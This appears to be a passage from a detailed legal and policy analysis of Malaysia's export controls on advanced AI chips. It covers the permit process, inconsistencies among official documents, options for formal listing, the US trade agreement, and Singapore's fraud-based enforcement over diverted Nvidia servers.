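The guideline sets out three steps, and a permit application follows if MITI asks for one.

The exporter first compares the product with Annex I, using the manufacturer's specifications and the product's Export Control Classification Number (the US list code), if it has one. A product that does not meet the thresholds can leave under normal export procedures. The exporter of a product that meets them, or that might, emails the AI Chips Assessment form to MITI's Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days before the shipment.

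The form asks for the chip model, its manufacturer and country of origin, the quantity and the route. It also asks who the end user is, whether that user is a military body, and whether anyone has sanctioned or flagged it. For the military question, "unknown" is an acceptable answer. The guideline tells companies to look for warning signs before they submit the form, such as:

- large deals with new or unknown companies;
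- shell companies as buyers;
- goods bound for a free zone, an area with relaxed customs rules, with no clear onward destination;
- far more chips than a data center seems to need.

Shipments through free zones are subject to the directive like any others.

The secretariat then tells the exporter by email whether a permit is necessary. Neither section 12 nor the guideline sets a deadline for that answer, so the 30-day minimum applies only to the exporter, and the ministry may take longer to reply.

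Since December 3, 2025, companies with an approved internal compliance program have been able to apply for permits that cover several shipments of AI chips. MITI considers these applications case by case. To get its program approved, a company needs arrangements including screening, training, audits and record keeping. A "bulk" permit covers repeated shipments to one country, and a "multiple-use" permit covers shipments to several countries. Both are valid for two years.

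This concession reduces the information MITI routinely receives. Holders of single-use permits must file proof of delivery within two months of export, while holders of the other two types keep the proof and provide it on request. All permit holders must keep their documents for six years. Because the main risk with AI chips is diversion after the first sale, routine proof of delivery is probably the most useful record MITI collects.

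In its *Announcements* (2025), MITI told freight forwarders that the directive also created "a legal liability" for them to ensure compliance. In October 2025, MITI and the US State Department's export control assistance program ran a workshop in Kuala Lumpur for forwarders and chip companies.

### The US license in a Malaysian application

Paragraph 5 of the directive requires a permit application to include the re-export license from the "originating countries" and the manufacturer's export control classification. The checklist attached to the form in the guideline includes "The US Re-export License (if applicable)".

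The two extra words matter whenever US law does not require a license. Suppose a data center in Johor returns a faulty H100 server to the manufacturer in California. No US re-export license exists for this shipment, because the goods are going back to the United States. A strict reading of the directive would therefore make the application impossible to complete. The guideline's wording avoids this problem and almost certainly reflects what MITI intends, though the directive is the more formal text.

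The word "originating" is also hard to apply to Nvidia's chips, which are designed in the United States but made mostly in Taiwan. A customs officer would normally judge origin by where the goods were made. Only the guideline names the United States as the country whose license MITI wants to see.

For shipments to China, the requirement in effect leaves the decision to BIS. BIS still presumes denial for re-exports from third countries, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities*, so a Malaysian distributor will rarely have a license to attach. Under the act, the authorities can set a deadline for a missing document and treat the application as withdrawn if it does not arrive. MITI can therefore stop the sale without judging the Chinese buyer or giving reasons for a refusal, as it would otherwise have to do.

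MITI relies on US licensing decisions, but a US license does not oblige it to issue a permit, and it may attach its own conditions. For a Chinese-made accelerator that meets the thresholds and contains no US technology, MITI would have no US decision to rely on, and under the strict wording of paragraph 5, the exporter would go to Beijing for a license.

### Does the directive cover only US chips?

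MITI said in its press statement that the permit requirement applies to chips "of US origin", but the directive has no such limit. Annex I covers any chip that meets the thresholds, whoever designed it and wherever it was made.

Both Baker McKenzie and Rahmat Lim's *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) conclude that the control does not depend on a chip's origin, and Rahmat Lim, a Kuala Lumpur firm, advises companies to review all their products. Their reading follows from section 12, which concerns how someone may use an item and does not mention its origin. MITI later took the same position at the WTO, where *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026), the record of Malaysia's July 2026 notification, describes the measure as covering "Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chips" in general.

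The broader text is easier to defend as a non-proliferation measure, since a Chinese or European accelerator is as useful for designing a warhead as an American one of equal performance. Most chips above the thresholds are American designs, so the statement probably describes the trade MITI had in mind, but exporters of other countries' chips should still follow the directive.

### Does it cover every export?

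The second gap is more serious. MITI announced in the press statement that "all exports" of the chips, along with transshipments and transits, required a permit with immediate effect. But in the next sentence it described section 12, which applies only if the exporter knows or suspects a prohibited use. The documents MITI published that day and afterwards are inconsistent.

| Document | Chips | When the duty applies | What the exporter must do |
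|---|---|---|---|
| MITI press statement | US origin | every shipment | get a permit |
| MITI directive | any origin | known or suspected use in a restricted activity | give 30 days' notice, then apply for a permit if MITI allows the shipment |
| MITI guideline | any origin | chip meets Annex I, or the exporter cannot tell | submit the assessment form 30 days ahead, then apply for a permit if MITI requires one |

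The directive, the guideline and the press statement treat the same sale differently. If a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sells a hundred H100s to a video company in Shanghai for recommending clips, and it has checked the buyer and has no reason to connect it with weapons, the directive itself requires nothing. Under the guideline, the distributor must send in the form, and according to the press statement, the sale needs a permit.

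The law firm Rahmat Lim writes that, on a plain reading of the directive and section 12, an exporter without knowledge or grounds for suspicion has no duty to notify, but the firm is unsure whether MITI will ask for notice in all cases. Baker McKenzie is similarly unsure how far MITI will scrutinize sales to Chinese technology companies for ordinary AI work. DNH, another law firm, repeats the ministry's description of section 12, in which an exporter must also act on a suspicion that someone will "misuse" an item. That word would cover much more than weapons work, but it does not appear in the act.

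The plain reading seems legally stronger, because a court would convict under section 12, and neither a press statement nor a guideline can widen an offense that carries up to ten years in prison. The heading "Unintentional or without knowledge" in the guideline's penalty table could lead a reader to think that an exporter with no suspicion also commits an offense. Under the act, the lower penalty under that heading applies to people who did not know that shipping without a permit was unlawful.

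MITI's one possible answer is the act's third trigger, which applies when the authorities inform a person that an item may go to a restricted activity. The directive omits this trigger, but MITI listed it in its slides of November 2025, and it resembles the letters that BIS used for the H20. MITI could argue that the directive itself informs every exporter, since its opening paragraph states that these chips "may be used in a restricted activity". The argument is weak, because the directive then limits the duty to exporters who know or suspect such use. A letter to a named company about a named buyer would be much easier to defend.

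The act also lets the minister designate foreign buyers as restricted or prohibited end users by an order in the Gazette, which does not depend on suspicion. Shipping even an unlisted item to a restricted user then requires a special permit, and shipping one to a prohibited user is an offense. This would let Malaysia block particular Chinese buyers without deciding whether AI chips belong on the list, though naming companies from its largest trading partner would strain diplomatic relations.

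The legal doubt probably matters less for careful companies than for others. A careful company can submit the form and wait a month, and it needs a US license anyway to export American chips to China. A trader who wants to avoid attention can stay silent and later claim to have suspected nothing, leaving prosecutors to prove otherwise.

The gap also affects how Malaysia can justify the measure internationally. Malaysia notified the WTO of "non-automatic" licensing, under which officials may refuse a license, and cited Security Council Resolution 1540 alongside the security and health exceptions in trade law. The resolution concerns weapons of mass destruction, so it fits the narrow reading well. If MITI required a permit for every accelerator, including those used for video recommendations, it would be relying mainly on the security exception.

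### A second set of rules in July 2026?

In late November 2026, The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reported that Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, said MITI had introduced additional requirements in "July 2026" for exports, transits and transshipments of high-performance US-origin AI chips. If that date were right, these requirements would be a successor to the 2025 directive.

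The date is almost certainly a mistake for July 2025. The phrase repeats the title of MITI's July 14, 2025 press statement nearly word for word. As of October 2026, MITI's posted notices for July 2026 concern a seminar and a new Strategic Trade Controller, and none announces a new measure on AI chips. Another report from the same month, The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, dates the permit requirement to July 2025. The WTO notification that Malaysia filed on July 17, 2026 may explain the confusion. It describes the existing control, still classes the chips as "unlisted", and cites no law newer than the 2010 act.

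### The enforcement record

MITI's notices and its ministers' public statements up to early December 2026 mention no prosecution or fine over AI chips under section 12. MITI has given no figures for assessment forms or permits, so outsiders cannot tell whether exporters complied, stopped shipping or ignored the directive.

The clearest evidence comes from the November 2026 scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that allegedly helped divert Nvidia chips to China. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, was not under investigation, citing the lack of credible evidence or a foreign request. MITI then said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether anyone had re-exported chips and, if so, whether they had done so lawfully.

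On November 18 Johari said he had seen no documents showing that data center tenants had traded or re-exported chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Investigators would check shipping manifests and customs declarations to find out who had shipped what, and when. The next day a deputy minister promised an independent review under Malaysian law, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

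The second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, then said that Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. Any chips that did leave may still have been exported legally, because on a plain reading section 12 required no approval if the exporter had no reason to suspect weapons use. In that case, the legal gap would be an obstacle to any prosecution.

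A more basic obstacle is that Malaysia has no license requirement for importing AI chips. The directive applies when chips leave the country, and officials have no register of arrivals to check departures against. On December 1, more than sixteen months after the directive took effect, Johari asked the United States for a list of buyers and told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips" (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*, The Straits Times).

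## Malaysia's choice over formal listing

AI chips are not on Malaysia's strategic item list. In July 2025 MITI said it was reviewing whether to add US-origin chips, and almost seventeen months later it has not announced a result or a deadline. When Malaysia notified the WTO of the control on July 17, 2026, it called the chips "unlisted strategic goods". The list last changed on June 2, 2025, six weeks before the directive, according to MITI's *Strategic Trade Act 2010 and Subsidiary Legislations*.

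The review may never lead to a list entry. On the day Malaysia notified the chips, it also notified ball bearings as unlisted goods, in the WTO's *Malaysia #11043 (v.1)* (2026), nineteen months after MITI first controlled the bearings by directive. MITI seems willing to leave a product under the catch-all for a long time.

Listing AI chips would settle the main doubt about the directive, which is whether an exporter with no suspicions has to do anything. Section 9 of the Strategic Trade Act requires a permit from anyone who exports, transships or moves a listed item through Malaysia in transit, whatever they know about the buyer. Listing would also extend the act's registration rules to brokers who arrange chip sales between foreign countries.

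Listing would not solve every problem that the Megaspeed scandal exposed. The act does not cover imports, so MITI would still have no record of who brings chips into the country. It also does not control how a company uses chips inside Malaysia. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said he could not see which law would apply to a company that bought GPUs for its own data center.

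### How an item gets onto the list

Section 7 of the act lets the minister prescribe "any items" as strategic by an order in the Gazette. In the 2010 bill printed by the Parliament of Malaysia, the section sets no technical criteria and does not require the minister to consult industry or put the order before Parliament. The main limit is the act's purpose, which is to control arms and activities that could support weapons of mass destruction. If anyone disputes whether a product belongs to a listed class, the Strategic Trade Controller decides.

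Each update amends a 2010 order. The minister published the latest one, the Attorney General's Chambers' *Strategic Trade (Strategic Items) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025), on May 2, and it took effect a month later. The order is in Malay and edits the old text phrase by phrase. It raises a size limit from 400 to 650 millimeters in two entries on equipment that can make centrifuge rotors. Many of its changes to the electronics category only add words such as "for the purposes of 3A001.a.7" to a technical note. Exporters cannot work from an order like this alone, so MITI also publishes a consolidated list.

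The order also shows that MITI closely follows the European Union's list. A new note on disabled firearms refers to the standards of authorities in EU or Wassenaar states, although Malaysia belongs to neither group.

This habit could put AI chips on the list without a separate decision about 3A090. The EU added its chip entry in November 2025, after Malaysia's last amendment. If MITI copies the current EU list in its next update, it will adopt the EU threshold of 6,000 and the additional band for datacenter chips. The RTX 4090, a gaming product, would then be in Annex I of the directive but not on the list. MITI could avoid having two definitions of an AI chip by leaving out the EU entry, replacing its numbers with the US ones, or withdrawing Annex I.

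### Listing by notification

MITI has proposed a quicker way to list items. According to Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia*, a client note on a consultation that closed in January 2025, the ministry wants to amend section 7(1) so that it can prescribe items "by notification or other form of announcement". The Controller would decide the form. MITI said Gazette orders make it hard to keep the list up to date.

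The change was one of 33 proposed amendments to the act and its regulations, along with five new provisions. Some of the others would also affect AI chips:

- Exporters would have to submit an end-use statement with every permit application.
- Officers would get stronger powers to check whether goods are listed, including by examining digital data.
- Brokers would have to register only if they deal in certain military items.

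The last proposal would undo one of the benefits of listing, because brokers of AI chips would still not have to register.

The bill is behind schedule. Bernama's *MITI Reviews Five Legislations To Strengthen Industrial Development* reported in February 2025 that the ministry planned to take the act to Parliament that year, and MITI wanted it to take effect on January 1, 2026. In November 2025, MITI Malaysia gave the date only as 2026, "TBD". English-language news reports up to early December 2026 do not mention the government introducing the bill. Until Parliament passes it, the minister can add chips to the list only by an order in the Gazette.

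### Which commitments bind Malaysia

Malaysian officials often mention international obligations when they discuss chip controls, but few of these commitments are legally binding, and none of the binding ones requires Malaysia to list AI chips.

| Commitment | Status in early December 2026 | What it requires of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Security Council Resolution 1540 | binding | effective controls on weapons-related materials, with a list where necessary |
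| WTO rules | binding | no duty to list, but export licensing needs an exception |
| Article 5.2 of the trade agreement with the United States | signed, not in force | alignment with US export controls if the agreement takes effect |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Malaysia is not a member | nothing |
| MITI's July 2025 statement | policy announcement | a review, with no promise to list |
| Ministers' promises to comply with US rules | political | nothing specific |

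For AI chips, the catch-all in section 12 meets the requirements of Resolution 1540 on paper. A critic citing the resolution would have a stronger case against Malaysia's enforcement than against its list. Officials who don't know which companies import the chips will struggle to find out whether any of those companies has supplied a weapons program.

WTO rules limit export controls. Article XI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) generally forbids restrictions on exports other than duties and taxes, including licensing systems that let officials refuse permits. Malaysia therefore needs an exception for its chip permits, and it invoked two. Article XX(b) allows measures necessary to protect human, animal or plant life or health. Article XXI allows measures to protect essential security interests, such as controls on trade that directly or indirectly supplies a military establishment,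 and action under the UN Charter to maintain peace.

The health exception is weaker than Article XXI, since Malaysia would have to show that restricting chip exports is necessary to protect life. Article XXI gives governments more discretion, although a WTO panel ruled in a 2019 dispute between Russia and Ukraine that panels can check whether its conditions exist. Malaysia did not specify which part of the article it relies on. The part on the UN Charter fits controls aimed at weapons of mass destruction, such as section 12. A list entry would cover every sale, so Malaysia would have to rely mostly on the part about military supply. Malaysia could defend either control more easily if it applied to all destinations.

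Malaysia cited Resolution 1540 in its notification on the chips but not in the WTO's *Malaysia #6424 (v.3)* (2023), which covers the goods on its list. It invoked the same two exceptions for the listed goods and added a third, for public morals. Leaving out the resolution is odd, because the case for citing it is stronger for the listed goods, many of which have much closer links to weapons than the chips do.

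In November 2026 the second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, told Bloomberg TV "We will comply", The Straits Times reported. Ministers' promises like this are political commitments that raise expectations in Washington, but they do not change the list or give a court anything to enforce.

### The export-control article of the trade agreement

The Agreement on Reciprocal Trade would demand much more of Malaysia. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and President Trump signed it in Kuala Lumpur on October 26, 2025. The text, in American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025), commits Malaysia in Article 5.2 to three things:

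- cooperating with the United States to regulate sensitive goods through existing multilateral regimes;
- aligning with "all unilateral export controls in force by the United States";
- ensuring that its companies do not "backfill or undermine" those controls, for example by supplying what US companies may not.

The article does not mention Malaysia's list. Under it, Malaysia would act "through its domestic regulatory process", so its government can choose the method. But the commitment covers all US controls, not just those on chips, including any later changes to them. The July 2025 directive would probably not meet it, because the directive applies only if the exporter knows or suspects a weapons use.

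MITI reads the article more loosely. Its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) says Article 5.2 "merely states" that the two countries will cooperate, subject to Malaysian law. USTR's summary, *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, also refers only to "cooperating on export controls". But alignment makes sense only as Malaysia's duty, because the United States does not need to align with its own controls, even though the sentence could grammatically be read as a single duty to cooperate, with alignment as one of its aims.

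Malaysia would get little in return under this article. The United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account when administering its export controls, but does not have to. The agreement also has no neutral tribunal. If either government thinks the other has broken a provision, it can act under its own law, after seeking consultations "when practicable".

The agreement is not in force. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other in writing that they have completed their legal procedures, or on another date they agree. MITI confirmed these terms to Parliament, according to Malay Mail's *Malaysia-US trade pact to take effect only after exchange of ratification notices* (2026). In Free Malaysia Today's *ART not ratified as US focusing on similar deals with Asean countries* (2026), Johari said the United States had not ratified it either, and that Malaysia's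 cost-benefit study could take six to twelve months.

On February 20, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled that Trump had exceeded his authority in imposing the tariffs that the agreement was meant to reduce. Johari then called the agreement "null and void", according to Malay Mail's *Johari* (2026). This political statement did not formally end the agreement, which either side can terminate with 180 days' written notice. A few days later, The Nation's *Malaysia says US trade pact no longer applies after tariff ruling* (2026) reported that Malaysia had received no formal notice from Washington.

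By the summer the government was again treating the agreement as one it might ratify. It applied to strike out a lawsuit over the agreement by five opposition MPs, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports that the minister promised assessments and talks with MPs before any decision.

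The agreement still affects Malaysia through tariffs. On November 25 the US Trade Representative proposed additional tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods. It was also considering up to 25 percent if the consultations, or Malaysia's commitments under the agreement, proved unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). Johari, who had called the agreement void in March, said Malaysia had until the first quarter of 2027 to argue its case and that he wanted to keep total tariffs within the agreement's 19 percent.

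Chip controls have been part of this bargaining from the start. Johari's predecessor, Tengku Zafrul Aziz, linked the July 2025 directive to the security section of the trade talks, according to The Sun's *Malaysia clarifies rare earth export terms with US under trade deal*. Washington could therefore ask for a list entry as part of a tariff settlement even if Malaysia never ratifies Article 5.2.

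### Four ways to follow the US entry

If Malaysia wants its controls to match 3A090, it has four main options:

- *Copy the numbers.* The minister writes the US thresholds into the list by an order in the Gazette.
- *Refer to the US entry.* The list covers whatever 3A090 covers, including after BIS amends it.
- *Update by notification.* The numbers are on the list, but MITI changes them by notice, as the proposed reform would allow.
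- *Keep the catch-all.* The numbers stay in Annex I of the directive, outside the list.

Malaysia already plans to use the second method for another purpose. Its proposed disclosure rules for data centers will cover only GPUs subject to US export controls, Johari told The Star in a reply that The Straits Times carried. BIS would, in effect, decide which chips Malaysian data centers have to report.

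The third method has precedents elsewhere. New Zealand law directs a senior official, the Secretary of Foreign Affairs and Trade, to maintain the list. MFAT's *Update to the New Zealand Strategic Goods List, July 2026* (2026) describes additions that the country made alongside "like-minded" states. Malaysia's proposal differs by letting the Controller decide the form of each announcement.

### If Washington raised the 4,800 line

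Suppose BIS replaces 4,800 with 8,000 throughout 3A090, with immediate effect. The 4,800 figure is currently the lower limit of paragraph a.1, the upper limit of paragraph b.1, and the point below which chips not meant for datacenters are exempt.

This change would remove fewer chips from the list than it seems to. The A100, with a TPP of 4,992, would leave a.1 but stay on the US list under a.2, because its density is 6.0. A datacenter chip with a TPP between 4,800 and 8,000 would come off the list only if its density were under 1.6, which requires more than 3,000 square millimeters of advanced silicon. The main effect would be on gaming chips such as the RTX 4090, which has a TPP of about 5,300 and would be covered by the wider exemption.

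The next morning, a distributor in Penang wants to ship 500 RTX 4090 cards to a chain of computer shops in China. The distributor has no reason to suspect a link to weapons, and US law no longer requires a license under 3A090.

If Malaysia had copied the US thresholds, the cards would still be on its list, and shipping them without a permit would be a crime. MITI would need a new order to remove them. The last order took effect a month after publication, and drafting took additional time. Section 7 sets no minimum period, though, and a one-line change could be faster. Meanwhile, MITI could grant permits, but only if it stopped requiring a US re-export license, which the distributor would no longer need or have.

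If the list referred to 3A090 as amended, the cards would come off it as soon as the US rule took effect, without any action by Malaysian officials. But the distributor and the customs officer would need to know what BIS had published that day. Any drafting errors in the US text, such as the reversed row that BIS corrected in February 2025, would also apply in Malaysia.

A court might reject a reference of this kind. Section 7 gives the minister the power to prescribe items, and a defendant could argue that the minister had handed that power to a foreign agency. The 2025 order does refer to outside documents, including a 1999 international standard for testing plastics, but adopting a fixed method of measurement is very different from adopting a foreign government's future decisions about what Malaysians may export.

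If MITI used notification, it could release the cards within days, as it can with a directive. Exporters would need to know which version applied on a given date. This is hard with the July 2025 directive because both versions carry the same date.

Under the catch-all, the cards would stay in Annex I until MITI changed it. Even then, on a plain reading of section 12, the distributor would not have to give notice. The guideline would still call for the assessment form 30 days ahead, so in practice an outdated annex would cause a month's delay.

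| Method | The cards the next morning | Speed | Legal certainty | Parliamentary control | Risk of controlling released chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the numbers | need a permit | weeks or months | high, with one dated text in the Gazette | indirect, through the minister | high until the next order |
| Refer to 3A090 as amended | free to go | immediate | low, because the text is foreign and the method open to challenge | almost none after the first order | lowest |
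| Update by notification | free once MITI acts | days | depends on how MITI dates and publishes notices | one vote on the reform | low |
| Keep the catch-all | no permit without a suspicion of weapons use | a day for the annex | low, because MITI's documents conflict | strongest, since Parliament set the weapons test | low, apart from the form |

Parliament has little say over any version of the list, because it would not vote on a Gazette order or a notice. It has more control over the catch-all, because neither the minister nor the Controller can extend section 12 beyond weapons of mass destruction unless Parliament amends the act.

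Delays in updating Malaysia's list matter more if BIS tightens its rules. For example, if Malaysia copied the US list and BIS then cut the threshold for datacenter chips to 1,000, whatever their density, a trader could ship the newly restricted chips until Malaysia issued its next order, subject only to the general duty in section 12 and US re-export rules.

Copying the US numbers is probably the best method available now. It needs no new law, gives exporters a clear text and covers sales that have no link to weapons. Its slowness matters less than it might, because BIS has never changed the 4,800 figure, and even a list that referred to 3A090 would have missed the H20 letter and the H200 rule. To limit overcontrol, MITI could announce that it will approve exports of listed chips that no longer need a US license. Notification would be better than copying if the amended act required notices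 to be numbered and dated, and old versions to stay public.

### Objections to closer alignment

Opponents of the trade agreement object mainly on grounds of sovereignty. Malaysiakini reported that in November 2026 the opposition member Wan Ahmad Fayhsal Wan Ahmad Kamal asked in Parliament whether Malaysia would have to sanction China, its "own largest trading partner", if the United States did. His question concerned Article 5.1, on import restrictions. MITI had earlier answered that the two governments would first hold talks, and that Malaysia would have to act only on shared concerns. The text is stricter, because once the United States notifies Malaysia of such a measure, Malaysia "shall" adopt an equivalent one or agree on a timeline.

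MITI also argues that the agreement protects Malaysia's autonomy because it requires no changes to Malaysian law (The Vibes, *Sovereignty and due process placed at the forefront*, 2025). This may well be true for AI chips, but it is not much of a safeguard, because the minister can already list any chip by order. Malaysia could therefore adopt US thresholds without a vote in Parliament. The objection about autonomy is strongest against a list that refers to the US entry, since a foreign agency would then decide what Malaysia controls. If MITI copies the US numbers into its own list, it at least has to decide whether to follow each US change.

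Others worry about trade with China, which came to 541.9 billion ringgit in 2025, or 17.7 percent of Malaysia's total trade. The United States matters because Malaysia had a 98 billion ringgit trade surplus with it that year, compared with a 146 billion ringgit deficit with China. The government replied to Wan Ahmad Fayhsal that it would enforce Malaysian law, and that data centers wanting advanced US chips must follow US rules.

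A list entry would probably do little harm to trade with China as a whole, because it would not name China and US law already requires a license for most of the chips in question. But it would give Beijing a Malaysian decision to complain about, whereas today MITI can say that exporters are only following US rules.

Data centers have the most money at stake in the debate, though little of the cost would come from listing. Data center and cloud projects made up 123.5 billion of the 350.4 billion ringgit of investment that Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that in the worst case the new US license requirement for chips going to Malaysia could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points. The Straits Times reported industry estimates that about half of Malaysia's data center capacity serves the Chinese market. Amir Hamzah replied that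 the big cloud companies in Malaysia are mostly Western and mainly use the capacity themselves. Johari told operators to go ahead with their projects because the restrictions affect only the most advanced US chips.

These losses would come from US restrictions on chips entering Malaysia and on Chinese customers. Malaysia's list controls exports, and data centers mostly keep their chips, so listing would affect them only when they returned faulty servers or sold old ones abroad. It would be a greater burden for companies that assemble, test or distribute AI hardware for export. Strong demand for AI-related products pushed Malaysia's exports to a record in the third quarter of 2026. A list entry would require permits to export any servers above the thresholds, even to the United States. MITI could ease this burden with its bulk and multiple-use permits, but small distributors without an approved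 compliance program would have to apply for each shipment.

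## Singapore's list and US export controls

Singapore has not adopted the US thresholds for AI chips, either on its strategic item list or in a directive on unlisted goods like Malaysia's. The government says that enforcing US export controls is a matter for the United States. But it does prosecute companies and people in Singapore who lie to get around those controls, mostly under fraud law, which applies whatever the product is.

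### The Strategic Goods (Control) Order 2025

The Singapore government sets its list in the schedule to an order under the Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002, which has been in force since January 1, 2003. The act covers the transfer and brokering of strategic goods and of anything that could help make weapons of mass destruction or the missiles to deliver them (Singapore Statutes Online, 2002). Singapore Customs administers it and issues the permits.

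The current order took effect on December 1, 2025, two months after publication. According to Singapore Customs' *Changes to the Strategic Goods Control Legislations* (2025), it draws on the 2024 versions of the Wassenaar Arrangement's munitions list and the European Union's dual-use list. Singapore belongs to neither body and adopts their lists voluntarily.

The government replaces the whole order instead of amending it. The 2024 order replaced the 2023 one on October 1, 2024, according to Singapore Customs' *SGCO 2024 Amendments Table* (2024). A companion order on brokers has to cite the current list, and the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Strategic Goods (Control) (Brokering) (Amendment) Order 2025* (2025) records changes to the companion order in 2020, 2021, 2023, 2024 and 2025. This suggests a new list almost every year. Customs publishes the old and new texts side by side, which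 makes the changes much easier to follow than Malaysia's phrase-by-phrase amendments.

Singapore copies the previous year's EU list, so its 2025 order has no entry for AI chips based on total processing performance (TPP). The EU's entry took effect on November 15, 2025, six weeks after Singapore published its order. The comparison in Singapore Customs' *Amendments to Strategic Goods (Control) Order (SGCO)* (2025) shows no changes to the computer category. In electronics, the changes concern microwave parts, test instruments, chipmaking equipment and some materials. For example, the frequency above which a signal analyzer needs a permit rose from 90 to 110 gigahertz.

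One older entry on Singapore's list covers some AI servers based on their performance. If Singapore kept the European performance limit for computers, a server with eight Nvidia H100s needs a permit for any destination, as it does in Malaysia.

Singapore's next order will be harder to write. Singapore Customs describes the European list as a combination of the four multilateral regimes' controls, but since November 2025 that list has also included the 500 series, which is based on a commitment among EU states. If Singapore copies the new list in full, it will control AI chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more, although no regime has agreed to control them. If it removes the 500 series, it will have to edit a list it has so far mostly copied.

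### The policy on foreign controls

Singapore's government distinguishes between internationally agreed export controls and those one country imposes alone. Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan said in February 2025 that Singapore was not legally obliged to enforce unilateral controls but would follow internationally agreed regimes, according to Malay Mail's *Nvidia chips for DeepSeek?* (2025). Tan See Leng, then the second trade minister, told Parliament the same month that companies should still take foreign controls into account where they apply. CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties to bypass US* reported that Tan also promised action under Singapore law against companies that use deception to evade those controls.

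Prime Minister Lawrence Wong restated the policy on November 17, 2026, the day after the United States announced a license requirement for advanced chips going to Singapore. He said it was not Singapore's job to carry out other countries' export controls, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. He promised "clear and firm action" against businesses that use Singapore to get around such controls, and offered to facilitate US checks on chips in the country.

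On November 18 the Ministry of Digital Development and Information said that its minister, Josephine Teo, had met the US export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler. They agreed to follow up on practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to advanced US technology, and acknowledged their agencies' strong record of cooperation. The terms reported in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* include no promise to list AI chips. Six days later Wong described the aim as a mechanism "where America can do its own enforcement", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

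Singapore's official statements differ on how firmly companies should follow other countries' export controls. Wong said the government wanted businesses to "comply with the export controls that other countries may have imposed", according to an AFP report published by The Standard as *Singapore invites US to inspect use of advanced AI chips* (2026). Singapore Customs' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) is weaker, telling traders to consider the implications of other countries' controls and make their own commercial decisions, with legal advice if necessary. Under this guidance, a distributor who openly sells single H100s to a video company in Shanghai without a US license breaks US law but probably not Singapore's.

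### Laws that do not need a listed chip

Several Singapore laws can apply to a chip that is not on the list.

| Law | What the offense depends on | Needs a listed item |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic Goods (Control) Act, list | shipping without a permit | yes |
| Same act, catch-all | shipping without a permit despite a known or suspected link to weapons of mass destruction | no |
| Customs and trade laws | a false declaration to the authorities | no |
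| Fraud law | a false statement made dishonestly, for example to a supplier | no |
| Money laundering law | handling the proceeds of a crime | no |

The catch-all requires a permit if the trader knows, has reasonable grounds to suspect, or has been told by the authorities that goods are likely to be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles that deliver them. Like Malaysia's, it does not cover conventional military uses, so it does little to prevent most of the sales that concern US officials.

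Singapore Customs audits past shipments and inspects suspicious cargo at entry and exit points and in free trade zones, according to its *Strategic Goods Control Overview*. Deputy Prime Minister Gan told Parliament in *Written reply to PQ on support measures for Singapore based firms* that the trade ministry and Customs had issued advisories on foreign chip controls and accurate permit declarations in April and June 2025.

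Singapore's most direct link to the US controls is its fraud law. A US server maker asks its customer who will use the equipment because the answer matters under US law. If the customer lies, Singapore prosecutors can charge it with fraud without proving that the server contained a controlled chip or that anyone broke a US rule. They also don't need to track US revisions, because suppliers change their questions when the US rules change. The effect is similar to that of a list that refers to 3A090 as amended, but no foreign agency gains power over Singapore's list.

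### The server case

An anonymous tip-off led to the fraud case over servers that were sent on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. The case has grown in stages since the first charges.

| Date | Charges and other steps |
|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | fraud charges against three men |
| April 2026 | fraud charge against a fourth person, over purchases from Dell |
| July 2026 | more fraud charges, and the first for money laundering; charges against four companies |
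| November 12, 2026 | 41 charges against a fifth person; charges against two more companies |
| January 4, 2027 | next court date for the fifth person and those two companies |

Most of the charges concern the Aperia group. According to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chips case*, prosecutors allege that three Aperia officers conspired between November 2023 and February 2025 to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers. Separately, they accuse a man of telling Super Micro that a company called Luxuriate Your Life would keep its servers and lease them out.

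Prosecutors alleged in November that Aperia International then sold 917 servers in 41 transactions to two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. The sales totaled more than US$100 million, or at least US$109,000 per server on average. Prosecutors treat the servers as the proceeds of fraud, so they can also charge the buyers. The fifth defendant, who was a director of Superphi, faces up to 10 years in prison and a S$500,000 fine on each charge. The maximum prison term for a first offense of shipping a listed item without a permit is two years.

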